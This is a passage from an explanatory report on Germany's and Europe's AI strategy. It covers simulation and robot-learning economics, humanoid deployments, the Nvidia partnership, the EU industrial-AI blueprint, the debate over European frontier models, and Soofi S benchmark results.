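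This is why engineers put the winning designs through a conventional simulation and, for important parts, a physical test. Industrial customers don't tolerate mistakes in AI-generated solutions, as Ciupek (2026) wrote in *So paukt KI Physik für Einsatz in der Industrie*, an article on the software company Autodesk. PhysicsX's platform connects to customers' existing simulation software, and Corbo tells them they can keep that software, which it would be unwise to give up.

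### When a simulation model pays for itself

PhysicsX doesn't publish its costs, so the prices in this example are assumptions. A car company wants to compare many body shapes. A conventional simulation takes 10 hours on 400 processor cores.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One conventional simulation | 4,000 core-hours at €0.05 | €200 |
| Training data | 1,000 conventional simulations | €200,000 |
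| Training the network | 8 GPUs for a week at €3 an hour each | about €4,000 |
| Engineers' work | 2 people for 3 months | €60,000 |
| One prediction | 10 seconds on one GPU | less than €0.01 |
| Checking | 1 design in 20 by conventional simulation | €10 per design |

The model costs €264,000 upfront. After that, each design costs about €10 instead of €200, so the company breaks even after about 1,390 designs. A team that wants to compare only 50 mirrors would waste money on the model, but a search through 10,000 shapes would cost about €364,000 with it instead of €2 million.

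Most of the upfront cost is for training data. If the company already has 1,000 suitable simulations from earlier projects, the upfront cost falls to €64,000 and the break-even point to about 340 designs. This is a good reason to value German companies' records, provided they include the shapes and settings as well as the results.

A large cloud also helps most with producing the training data. The 1,000 simulations don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. Running them one after another takes nearly 14 months, but a company that rents enough computers to run 100 at a time can finish in just over four days.

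However, the Munich chips suit some steps better than others. Developers wrote much of the conventional simulation software for ordinary processors, although Siemens is adapting its whole simulation range to GPUs. The B300s that Telekom is adding are poor at 64-bit arithmetic, so they will mainly speed up training the network, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the upfront cost in this example.

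### How robots learn from people and simulation

A robot's control policy is the model that turns camera images, other sensor readings and a task into movements, often ten or more times a second. Developers usually begin with demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records what the robot senses and what the person does. They then train the policy to predict the person's next movement.

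The policy copies people well as long as the situation resembles the demonstrations. But a small slip can leave the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement is likely to be worse. If a task has 20 movements, and the policy gets each one right 99 percent of the time but cannot recover from a mistake, it completes only 82 percent of its attempts. At 1,000 parts a shift, somebody would have to step in about 180 times.

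Better sensing can prevent some of these slips. In October, Neura Robotics (2026), a robot maker from Metzingen near Stuttgart, introduced a control model called Neuron AI that combines 3D vision with touch, sound, language and memory. Touch is useful because a robot's hand often blocks the camera's view of the part it is holding.

Developers also train the policy in simulation. A program rewards it for success, and over many attempts the training makes the movements that led to success more likely. One GPU can simulate thousands of simple robots at once, and 4,000 of them together collect more than five months of practice in an hour. The simulated robots can drop parts and fall over without breaking anything.

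The simulated world is slightly wrong. Programs calculate the movement of a rigid arm through empty air quite accurately, but they are much less reliable on friction, bending cables or an oily part slipping between a gripper's fingers. A policy may even learn a trick that works only because of such an error. To prevent this, developers randomly vary the friction, weights and lighting so that the real values fall within the simulated range, but this works only for the properties they think to vary.

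After simulation, developers test the policy on real robots, record the failures and retrain the policy with added demonstrations of how to recover. In *The most common failure isn't a bad model* (Isenberg, 2026), Richard Ahlfeld of the American cloud company CoreWeave says that robots fail on data missing from their training and that synthetic data is credible only up to a point. After visiting Agile Robots in Munich, Christa (2026) similarly reported in *Wo hierzulande Roboter Roboter bauen* that training data was the main bottleneck there.

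Neura plans to open ten "Gyms" worldwide where robots can practise, five of them by the end of 2026, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Neura Robotics in Metzingen*. One in Aachen, with the technical university RWTH, will cover about 3,000 square metres. Real robots repeat tasks there for a particular customer, with simulation alongside.

### What a fleet adds

Once robots work for customers, they send back recordings of their daily attempts, which also become training data. Engineers pick out the failures, train an improved policy, test it and install it on every robot in the fleet, so that one robot's failures can improve how the others handle the same part.

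Neura calls its system for this the Neuraverse. In *NVIDIA and Deutsche Telekom Partner to Advance Germany's Sovereign AI*, Hacker compared it to an app store, with skills such as welding and ironing. In September Neura announced that it was taking over ADLATUS, a maker of cleaning robots. The announcement, *NEURA takes over ADLATUS Robotics* (2026), describes the robots already in use as a valuable basis for developing and testing new abilities.

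Robots in a fleet can learn less from each other if they have different hands and cameras, because a movement that works for one may not work for another. Shared learning also depends on customers' consent. Neura Robotics says that every deployment adds to a shared pool of knowledge, while Schwarzwälder Bote reports that partners in the Gyms keep control of their data. Both can be true only to the extent that partners agree to share, and a manufacturer may not want competitors' robots to benefit from its production methods.

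Agile Robots has the larger base of machines in factories. It reports more than 20,000 installed systems, according to Sacra's *Agile Robots' Installed Base Edge*. Sacra sees them as a source of data that rivals will find hard to match. This may overstate their value, since an arm that repeats a fixed program produces little new information, and some customers probably don't let recordings leave the plant.

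### How many robots are at work

Both companies have far more robot arms than humanoids at work, and the arms bring in the money. In May, Neura was already earning money from its arms, but its humanoid, the 4NE1, was available only as a pre-series model for €60,000 to €100,000, as Ermisch (2026) reported in *AI that gets hands-on*. A month later, eWeek reported in *Germany's Neura Robotics Hits $7B Valuation, Plans to Build 6,000 Humanoid Robots* that the company aimed to build 6,000 humanoids in 2026. To reach that target by New Year, Neura would have to build nearly 190 a week from late May.

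Agile Robots now makes its Agile One humanoid in series, according to a November dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Münchner Start-up Agile Robots erhält 500 Millionen Dollar*. People still do the final assembly (Ciupek, *GTC in Berlin*, 2026). The company also plans a smaller humanoid with Nvidia for universities and corporate research labs, according to Reuters' *Germany's Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia* (2026). These robots will be used for research rather than factory production. The company plans to make 1,000 to 2,000 of them next year, according to TechNode's *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership* (2026).

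The best data on humanoids in production come from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, which used robots from the American company Figure. Over ten months, a Figure 02 placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 operating hours, according to BMW figures cited in Hannover Messe's *Robotics Is Rolling in Money* (2026). That is about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. According to the article, the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Ten full months of such shifts would come to more than 2,000 hours, so the robot must have started them partway through the period or stood idle for much of it.

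The same article, citing unnamed "market observations" rather than BMW, reports that 40 of the newer Figure 03 robots now work at the plant for about $25 an hour each. At the older robot's pace, this would cost about 35 cents a part.

| Robots | Number | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile Robots, all installed systems | more than 20,000 | installed, mostly not humanoid | company figure in Sacra |
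| Agile One humanoid | no figure | series production | Ostfriesen-Zeitung |
| Agile Robots' small humanoid | 1,000–2,000 | planned for 2027, for research | TechNode |
| Neura humanoids | 6,000 | target for 2026 | eWeek |
| Figure 03 at BMW in Spartanburg | 40 | paid production work | Hannover Messe |
| HMND 01 humanoid at Siemens in Erlangen | no figure | test announced in April 2026 | Siemens |

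Neither of the two humanoids that the table lists with a named factory is German. The HMND 01 comes from Humanoid, a company in London. German manufacturers are willing to try such robots, but neither Neura nor Agile Robots has yet published results comparable to those of the Spartanburg pilot. The two companies may also have trouble finding buyers, since Hannover Messe cites an assessment from June that the supply of humanoids already exceeds demand.

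### What a cloud can do for robots

A rough calculation shows why developers complain about data more than chips. Training a policy with 3 billion parameters on 10,000 hours of demonstrations would take about four days on 100 of Munich's B200s. If the computer records ten moments a second and turns each into 500 tokens, mostly small patches of camera images, the recordings contain 180 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two for the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so ten passes through the data take about 32,000 billion billion operations. The four-day estimate assumes that each B200 runs at a realistic 900 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic.

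Six people would need about a year to record the demonstrations, and a cloud ten times as large would shorten that by less than four days.

The Munich centre can help much more by producing simulated practice. Nvidia said in November 2025 that Agile Robots would use the centre to generate and curate large datasets as well as to train its models. Generating data would explain why Agile Robots needs so much computing power, since training on demonstrations alone might not require it.

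A working robot has to do most of its computing on board. The policy in this example needs about 30 teraFLOPS to choose ten movements a second, which a computer inside the robot can provide. Sending the images to Munich for processing would add a delay, and a robot holding a heavy part can't pause to wait for a slow network.

Neura's choice of cloud also shows that a robot maker looks for more than fast chips. In June 2025, Nvidia presented the company as a future user of the German centre. In April 2026, Neura chose Amazon's cloud division, AWS, to run the Neuraverse, including training and the exchange of data between robots. *NEURA Robotics and AWS Enter Strategic Collaboration to Accelerate Physical AI* (Amazon, 2026) cites Amazon's available computing power, ready-made training services and global reach. Amazon also said it would explore using Neura's robots in its warehouses, where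 they could collect the real-world data that Neura needs. Telekom has no such warehouses, though Neura may still use the Munich centre for some of its work.

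## The case for building on industrial strength

Supporters of Germany's strategy argue from what the country's companies already have. Their case has four steps:

- German companies have machines, customers and engineering knowledge that a rival cannot quickly buy.
- Their machines and factories produce data that the developers of general models lack.
- A specialised model trained on such data is cheap enough for Germany to afford.
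- Germany can therefore lead in AI for the kinds of products it already sells.

Suppose a company has 2,000 bottling machines in its customers' plants, and each one records motor current, vibration and temperature. The company then has recordings of how the machine's motor behaves in the week before a bearing fails. The developers of a general model had no such recordings, though their model may have learned everything in print about bearings. The company's engineers can also tell which stoppages came from a worn bearing and which from a badly set valve, and the recordings would be much less useful for training without that knowledge. Once it has trained a model, the company can sell the model to customers who already call the company when a machine stops.

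The cost is manageable too. The robot policy in the earlier example needs 100 GPUs for about four days, which costs roughly €30,000 at €3 per GPU-hour. Paying six people €5,000 a month each to record demonstrations for a year would cost €360,000. Computing is only about 8 percent of the total, and the rest pays for work German companies know how to do.

But if a company in Stuttgart can train such a model for under half a million euros, so can one in Shenzhen or Ohio. The low cost lets Germany take part, but any lead has to come from its data, engineers and customers. The argument also depends on companies using their data and, where one firm has too little, combining it with other firms' data, which supporters often leave unsaid.

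### Who makes the argument

At an investment summit in Berlin on 19 October 2026, Chancellor Merz called the Mittelstand Germany's biggest advantage and asked its companies to open their doors to AI. He described the data they already hold as "a real secret and a real advantage", as Stanciuc reported in *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* (2026). His request implies that these companies are not yet using their data fully.

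Economy Minister Reiche puts more weight on the machines. In August she all but conceded the language-model race, but said Germany must not squander its chance in industrial AI, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Reiche sieht Potenzial für KI in der deutschen Industrie* (2026). In the newspaper's summary, she also points to the data from Europe's complex production processes. By November she was calling the combination of German industry and AI a "mega-chance", as Euronews reported from the Digital Summit.

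Thomas Saueressig, the SAP board member responsible for customers, made the case most confidently. In March he told the news agency AFP that industrial AI is where Europe can "succeed big time around the globe", because of its industrial knowledge, data and competence (Reeves, 2026, *Europe should focus on industrial AI, SAP says*). He said Europe should not think only about language models and should also talk about models for specific industries.

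Reeves adds that industrial applications, such as drawing up construction plans and wiring electrical devices, are typically smaller and use less energy than the big developers' models. This supports the argument that Germany can afford to compete, but the claim is the reporter's. Among the people quoted here, only Krüger of DFKI relies much on it. He hopes smaller models will let Germany catch up without taking a gamble as large as America's. Krüger, who also spoke to AFP, was more cautious than Saueressig. He said that nobody knows where the race will end, so nobody is justified in saying that Europe has lost it. His argument gives Europe a reason to keep trying, but doesn't show that it is likely to win.

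The fullest written version of this case is *Europe's second chance on AI* (2026), a commentary by Candelon, Evgeniou and Ramge in the American business magazine Fortune. They expect the next round of AI innovation to depend more on industry-specific data, know-how and scientific talent than on computing power alone. Unlike the politicians, they also argue that a start-up needs customers even more than investors, and that Europe has hundreds of large industrial companies that could buy its product. Those companies could later buy the start-up itself, so its founders would not have to wait for a stock-market listing or an offer from an American technology giant.

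This may be the best part of the case, because it explains how an advantage in manufacturing could become an advantage in software. Agile Robots and PhysicsX both developed while selling to or working with industrial companies. However, German manufacturers don't have to buy from European start-ups, and PhysicsX has also taken its product to Singapore.

Candelon and colleagues report that the EU produces 2.2 million graduates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, nearly 60 percent more than the 1.4 million in the United States. But the EU also has about 110 million more people, so its lead per head is only about a fifth. They give no figure for China, although they say it may be an even bigger competitor than the United States in bringing AI into the physical world. They put Europe's share of venture funding for AI at about 12 percent in 2024, compared with roughly 74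 percent for American start-ups. They still think Europe could win over 25 percent of the market for the next generation of AI, in line with its contribution to research and industry. They don't calculate how Europe would reach that share, so the figure is a hope about what Europe deserves.

They even see an advantage in Europe's late start. American companies have put hundreds of billions into today's kind of foundation model, while European developers are free to start with a different kind. The idea is attractive, but Germany's government plans to build on Nvidia's existing models instead.

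| Speaker | Machines, knowledge or customers | Data | Low cost of specialised models | Position or interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krüger | in part | yes | yes | heads a research centre that would gain projects |
| Merz | yes | yes | no | under pressure to revive growth |
| Reiche | yes | yes | no | responsible for industrial policy |
| Saueressig | yes | yes | wants such models, but not because of cost | SAP sells business software and AI tools |
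| Candelon and colleagues | yes | yes | in part | private equity, AI start-ups and consulting |

All five rely on data, so the case would be seriously weakened if industrial data turned out to be worth little. Koerte of Siemens goes further on this point than any of them.

Several of the speakers also have a commercial interest in this argument. SAP's share price had fallen heavily in the months before Saueressig's interview, because investors feared that new AI products would threaten its business. SAP would benefit if companies needed specialised models built on the data in their business software. Candelon is a partner in a private equity firm, and Evgeniou and Ramge helped found an initiative for European AI start-ups. Their commentary presents this to investors as one of the decade's most compelling opportunities. They may still be right, and people who sell to factories do know what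 factories ask for, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from people with nothing at stake.

### The declaration with Nvidia

The argument became a formal plan on the day of Merz's appeal, when the economy and research ministries signed their declaration of intent with Nvidia. The partners aim to "systematically bring industrial AI into widespread use" and to build an industrial AI ecosystem in Europe, according to Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI*. They want to develop AI models that can operate robots, machines and cars.

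A declaration of intent doesn't normally oblige its signatories to act, and this one is typical in setting no budget or timetable. Stanciuc found that the economy ministry had given no details, and that what was known came from Nvidia's blog.

Four days before the signing, the business newspaper Handelsblatt had described a much more substantial proposal. Public investment would have run to hundreds of millions of euros, and Berlin was expected to pay for computing capacity and model training on Deutsche Telekom's cloud, according to EconoTimes' *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan* (2026). At €3 per GPU-hour, even €200 million would rent all 10,000 GPUs of the Munich centre's first stage for about nine months. The government may still intend to spend the money, but it has not said so.

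The planned open models are supposed to draw on German industrial data and engineering expertise. EconoTimes describes Nvidia's Nemotron and Cosmos as possible starting points, which is more tentative than the government's first description. Nemotron consists of open language models, datasets and training recipes. Cosmos is a family of "world models", which learn from video and other data how a physical scene is likely to develop, such as where a box will go when a gripper releases it.

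A manufacturer would download one of these models and train it further on its own records. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) promotes the models on the grounds that organisations can customise them with local data and run them on infrastructure they control. Briski writes for Nvidia, which can afford to give models away because it earns its money mainly from the chips that run them. The offer is still a good one for a small manufacturer, because it gets the expensive general training free and pays only for the further training.

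Openness is a problem for the German argument, though, because if companies pool their data to train an open model, competitors in China and the United States can download it too. A company that trains a private model on its own data keeps its secrets but has far fewer examples to train on. As a compromise, companies could share general data, such as how common materials bend or wear, and keep the settings of particular machines private. The government has not explained which data it would want shared and which kept private.

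About a dozen German companies were expected to take part, among them Siemens, the carmaker Audi and Black Forest Labs, a Freiburg start-up known for image-generating models. On the morning of the signing, the government-backed site deutschland.de named these three in *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia also plans to invest in four German start-ups as part of a commitment of nearly $10 billion across Europe, but EconoTimes reported that it did not disclose the size of these investments. Only one of the four, Agile Robots, makes machines for factories. Avelios Medical makes hospital software, Mirelo generates sound for videos and Reflex Aerospace builds satellites.

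The intended beneficiaries include the small and medium-sized companies of the Mittelstand, which are to be brought in through the Plattform Industrie 4.0 network. The government has so far announced no computing vouchers, no engineers to help with the first project and no rules on who would own a model trained on a company's data. Cautious owners might reasonably wait, because Merz is asking them to contribute their data, their most valuable asset, before anyone has told them what they will get in return.

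### The EU's blueprint

The European Commission has adopted much the same argument. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said before an EU summit in Dublin on 13 November that Europe could benefit greatly from AI by using data from its strong manufacturing industry, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026). On 30 November her special envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave her a blueprint for industrial AI. At the press conference she said that engineering know-how and industrial data could let Europe lead the world in this field, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*.

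Snabe, the Commission's envoy, was once co-chief executive of SAP and became chairman of Siemens' supervisory board in 2018. Few people know more about industrial software or have closer ties to the two German companies that sell most of it.

His blueprint covers far more than factories, with six priority sectors (health, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics) and four layers of technology (AI models, governance, energy and computing, and semiconductors). Each of the ten areas has an initiative with a vision for 2030 and steps to take within 12 months. One initiative would raise Europe's computing capacity to 15 percent of the world total, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). Snabe also asks for simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing.

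This breadth fits poorly with Germany's original case for industrial AI, which was that a smaller competitor should choose a field and concentrate on it. The plan covers hospitals, farms, satellites, chips and "globally competitive" AI models. That range could be defended on the grounds that the EU's 27 members have different strengths and that factories need chips and models from somewhere, but it means advanced manufacturing has to share money and attention with nine other areas.

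The blueprint is not binding. The Commission will review the recommendations, and the public can comment until 22 January 2027, according to The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026). Snabe thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The consultation alone will take nearly two of those months. He had, however, planned to report in March and brought the work forward because AI was advancing so quickly.

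In a press release that day, Bitkom (2026) welcomed what it called the EU's draft strategy for industrial AI and asked for concrete implementation. The association's members would supply much of the technology, so its response is predictable, but the request is fair.

### Whether the bet buys time or a future

Krüger supports the strategy, but he doubts that industry will remain the most important sector and recommends a move towards digital services. Services of all kinds already make up more than two-thirds of German output, so he presumably means importance for exports and well-paid jobs. If he is right, Germany could win at industrial AI while industry shrinks as a part of the economy.

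The Economy Ministry forecasts that AI in industry could add at least one percentage point to annual growth. Manufacturing is about a fifth of the German economy, so it would have to grow about five points faster every year to add a full point to national growth by itself. If its share fell to 15 percent, it would have to grow nearly seven points faster. Siemens reports productivity growth of only 7 percent a year even at Erlangen, its showcase site. The forecast is easier to believe if it also counts gains among the firms that supply industry with software and other services.

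Those services could reconcile the strategy with Krüger's advice. The bottling-machine company can use AI in two ways, with very different prospects. Suppose it sells 200 machines a year at €500,000 each and spends €90 million making them. If AI cuts that cost by 5 percent, the company saves €4.5 million a year. But its competitors can buy similar tools, and once they have made the same saving, competition will lower prices and most of the saving will go to customers. If the company's sales fall by half, its saving will also fall by half.

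It could also sell a service that predicts failures. If the owners of half its 2,000 installed machines paid €10,000 a year, the service would bring in €10 million. That income would hold up for years after a fall in new sales, because the old machines would still be running and their owners would still want to avoid stoppages. The company would have turned its data into a digital service of the kind Krüger recommends. (The figures are invented, and a real company would have to subtract the cost of running the service.)

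Cheaper production mostly gives manufacturers more time to adapt, while selling AI to other companies could keep bringing in revenue after the boom in machine sales ends. Siemens and SAP already sell software and need little persuasion. A family firm with 200 employees that has always earned its money from steel and motors would have to change much more, and neither Merz's appeal nor the declaration explains how it could.

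Even services depend on manufacturing, because a company that stops selling machines will eventually have none to collect data from or sell services for. If its machines last 15 years, it has roughly that long to find customers who own other makers' equipment, but new Chinese machines may come with a Chinese service.

In February 2026, Krüger estimated a window of five to ten years, which would end between 2031 and 2036. The causal models that Gupta of BMW is waiting for may not be ready until 2031, so a company that wants to make the change in time will have to start selling services with the models available today.

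## The case for European frontier models

Most of the models available today are American or Chinese, including those that German industrial AI would build on. If a manufacturer adapts Nvidia's Cosmos to control its grippers, it can keep the adaptation, but Nvidia decides when to release the next version and on what terms. Some people therefore think Europe must be able to build frontier models as well as specialised ones.

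Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, made the case for European frontier models in an October 2026 essay titled "Build or surrender". According to KIberblick's *Mistral-Chef* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, he fears a repeat of the internet, where Europe built applications on other people's platforms. European companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. He thinks AI could turn out worse, because nobody owns the internet's basic protocols, while the owner of a model can raise its price, restrict its use or withdraw it. Mensch also counts reliance on other people's open models as dependence. A company can keep an open-weight model it has downloaded, but has no say over the next version.

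Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees with him. Max Junestrand of Legora, a Swedish maker of legal software, thinks a competitive European frontier lab is unrealistic and would build applications on models bought from others. Mensch and Junestrand each recommend what their own company does.

German Economy Minister Reiche has more or less conceded the language-model race, but Digital Minister Wildberger told Handelsblatt that he favours a European frontier model, according to osna.fm's *Wildberger Calls for Self-Sustained European AI Powerhouse Model*. He sees it partly as a matter of security and wants it to fund itself eventually.

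### Cyron and Jitsev's four reasons

Two researchers at Germany's Helmholtz centres, Christian Cyron and Jenia Jitsev, make a fuller argument in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open, frontier models*. Cyron directs an institute for materials modelling at Hereon, and Jitsev heads an AI lab at Jülich. They accept that using American and Chinese open-weight models is legitimate and important, but give four reasons for building European ones too.

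The most urgent reason for Europe to build its own frontier models is that it could lose access to new models developed elsewhere. Developers decide with each release whether to publish the weights, and governments can stop them from doing so. Nobody has yet shown that an older open model can be adapted to match the next generation, so losing access could set Europe back in every field at once.

Cyron and Jitsev also want Europe to understand the risks of frontier models. How a model behaves depends largely on its training data and methods, which are extremely hard to work out from the finished parameters. They expect frontier models to be deeply embedded in business and public administration by the 2030s, and think that only people who have built such models can assess them thoroughly.

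Their other two reasons are opportunity and research. The builders of a new model can use it first and keep it to themselves for as long as they like. Scientists cannot properly study how such models acquire their abilities without access to the data, code and decisions behind their training.

These reasons call for different models. Europe would need one of the best models to exploit new abilities before anyone else. It would need a model good enough to replace what it had lost as insurance against a cut-off. An open pipeline is useful at a much smaller scale, because scientists can change the training data and learn from the effect even in a model that no company would buy. But small models may be a poor guide to the risks of large ones.

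Cyron and Jitsev don't say how large their model should be or what it would cost. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), estimates that a similar idea, a European public institution for frontier AI, would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* reports that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, a two-year delay would raise the cost of a model from €1 billion to over €12 billion.

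### Europe 2031 and its critics

In June 2026, a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published Europe 2031, a story about how the continent could lose control of its future. They agree that dependence is dangerous but doubt that Europe can still compete in large language models.

In Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), an open model with strong hacking abilities sets off a wave of ransomware in 2027, and organisations that switched to weaker European AI providers suffer most. The United States and China then ban open frontier models. In 2029 Washington rations frontier AI by country and halves most of Europe's share of American cloud computing. A year later, the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and toolmakers for their floor space and industrial data. This would be a bad outcome for the German strategy, because the data would prove valuable but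 an American company would benefit from it.

The authors put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 5 percent and America's at 80. They think Europe should make itself indispensable instead of half self-sufficient, and they make five recommendations:

- Build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity, partly with American companies, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models.
- Form a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea to bargain together.
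- Make it easier for firms to reorganise around AI, while giving displaced workers income support and retraining.
- Expand robotics and industrial AI, open industrial data to domestic developers, and screen foreign investment in manufacturers.
- Offer voters a positive vision of what AI can do.

In July, Frederike Kaltheuner, who writes on technology policy, published a long reply to *Europe 2031*, titled *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* (Kaltheuner, 2026). She starts with what its target would require. *Europe 2031* calls for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's AI computing power by 2031, which by her account means 55 gigawatts, up from about 2 today. Running continuously, that would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than all of Germany used in 2024. She then questions five premises.

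Europe 2031 assumes that AI will transform the economy within years. Kaltheuner cites the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that even transformative technologies spread slowly and unevenly. But she overstates her case when she says the scenario depends on adoption without friction. In the scenario, Europe adopts AI more slowly than the United States, which is one reason it falls behind.

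Kaltheuner's evidence is better on whether the leading models will stay ahead. She cites the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that the gap between the frontier and the models behind it had shrunk from as much as one to two years in 2023–24 to three or four months. A permanent lead would require that trend to reverse, which could happen if AI starts to speed up AI research. The published gap may also leave out models that laboratories hold back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Still, Kaltheuner is right that the prediction of a permanent lead goes against the recent trend.

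She also doubts that frontier models will make their owners rich. The laboratories have together lost tens of billions, and if their models become interchangeable, prices will fall towards the cost of computing. Their profitability matters less to Europe's choice than she suggests, because a country can depend on a product whose maker loses money.

The premise she considers most important is that countries gain by using frontier models even if they don't own them. But Europe would keep only what was left after the model and cloud companies had taken their share, and a cheaper model might be good enough. In a hypothetical example, a frontier model saves a company €100 of work and costs €60 to use, while an open model saves €80 and costs €10 to run. The company gains €40 from the frontier model and €70 from the open one. Which model yields the larger gain will vary by task, and neither side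 has calculated this for a whole economy.

Finally, Kaltheuner questions whether Europe can count on robotics. Amazon has more than a million industrial robots and also rents out the cloud computing that European rivals such as Neura use to train theirs.

Kaltheuner's most damaging objection is to the guaranteed access. In the paper's own scenario, the US government cuts Europe's computing allocation in 2029 because capacity is scarce, and Europe cannot stop it. It is hard to see why a guarantee made in 2026 would have prevented this.

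Five weeks earlier, Europe 2031's *About* (2026) had answered some of this, saying that the story is not meant as a prediction and that Silicon Valley's forecasts have held up far better than those of European sceptics. That is a fair reply on the speed of AI, but it does not address who keeps the gains or how Europe would enforce a guarantee.

Kaltheuner doesn't want Europe to spend billions copying OpenAI. She suggests Europe could train smaller models, adapt open ones, or do both as a hedge, but doesn't recommend one option over the others. European developers are already trying most of these options.

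### What Europe has built so far

The German project is Soofi, short for Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models. The German AI Association coordinates it, and the Economy Ministry pays for it. Its partners include two Fraunhofer institutes, the Technical University of Darmstadt, the company ellamind, and DFKI, the research centre that Krüger runs.

In December 2025, *SOOFI* (Abolhassan, 2025) announced a language model with 100 billion parameters. The model the consortium has presented so far, Soofi S, has only 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheap to run. Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi* describes larger models as a future step.

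The consortium wants Soofi S to handle technical and regulatory documents, write code and serve as a base for companies' own applications. In Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*, the technical lead, Nicolas Flores-Herr, calls it a foundation for industrial AI rather than another general chatbot. Soofi is an attempt to combine the first two German positions by building specialised models on top of a domestic general one.

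The German model presented in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) depends more on Nvidia than the word "sovereign" suggests. Its developers copied the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano without changes and used Nvidia's training software and many of its datasets. Nvidia can't take back what it has published, but if it published nothing more, the developers would have to design their next model themselves.

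The shared architecture does make for an unusually clean comparison, because the main difference between the two models is the training data. The team compared Soofi S with 15 open models, including these two:

| Test (percent) | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English average | 77.3 | 76.7 | 81.3 |
| German average | 85.3 | 80.7 | 87.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 73.8 | 72.2 | 67.1 |
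| LBPP (programming) | 31.0 | 38.1 | 32.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 51.4 | 51.6 | 60.3 |

The extra German text clearly helped, though Qwen3.5, a Chinese model of similar size, is ahead on both averages. The averages may overstate Soofi S's ability, because its developers deliberately trained it on reworded practice questions from 25 standard tests. By mistake, the same dataset included reworded questions from the actual GPQA science exam. Outsiders noticed, and the team disclosed the mistake and removed GPQA from the averages. Soofi S beats Nemotron on HumanEval, an older programming test, but is seven points behind it on LBPP, a programming test designed with such leaks in mind.

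Droste and colleagues did not include closed frontier models. A rough comparison is possible with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of May 2024, which scored 72.6 percent in the MMLU-Pro paper. Soofi S scored 51.4 percent. The gap should narrow with further training, because Soofi S is a base model that developers still have to train to follow instructions, while GPT-4o was a finished assistant. But Soofi S is not a frontier model, and its developers don't call it one.

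Accounts differ on whether the public can use Soofi's model. In July, Soofi's *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models* page said that the consortium was testing the model with industrial partners and had not released it for general use. In September, *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) reported that the weights were public. In October, the Science Media Center, which collects experts' comments for journalists, still expected a Soofi model "soon". Most likely, the consortium first published the base model for developers, and the Science Media Center was referring to a later version.

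Mistral's Large 4 is a more serious contender. It has about a trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once. Mistral presented it on 6 October and released the weights later that month. The company calls it the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, finance and manufacturing. Even if true, that claim does not show that Large 4 is at the frontier, because it covers only three fields and leaves out the closed American models.

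A German manufacturer could nevertheless run Large 4 in Germany. At 8 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the roughly 1,440 gigabytes of memory on one of Munich's eight-chip B200 servers. At €3 per GPU-hour, the server would cost €24 an hour, or about €210,000 for a full year. Large 4 would still be a foreign model for a company in Cologne, as KIberblick points out, though it would be subject to European law.

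Two other releases are closer to Soofi S in the computing they need. Kumar's *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (2026) reported that the German AI company Aleph Alpha published Kolibri on 3 October, with 78 billion parameters, of which about 3.5 billion are active. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) judged that it was not the best open reasoning model but had advantages in German, legal compliance and efficiency. On 3 December the EU-funded consortium OpenEuroLLM released a base model with 9 billion parameters. Its architecture closely follows that of the Chinese model Qwen 3, according to KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026). The consortium is publishing the training data, code and logs as well as the weights, which comes close to the open pipeline Cyron and Jitsev want, though at a small scale.

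### How much computing a frontier model needs

Soofi S has 3.2 billion active parameters, and the team trained it on 26.68 trillion tokens. Assuming six operations per active parameter for each token, as with the robot policy, training took about 5 × 10²³ operations.

The team used up to 512 of Munich's B200s and about 253,000 GPU-hours. Each chip therefore averaged about 560 teraFLOPS, a quarter of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The job would have taken 21 days with all 512 chips running continuously, but it took 50, from 24 March to 13 May. The team must therefore have used fewer chips for much of that time or had long pauses.

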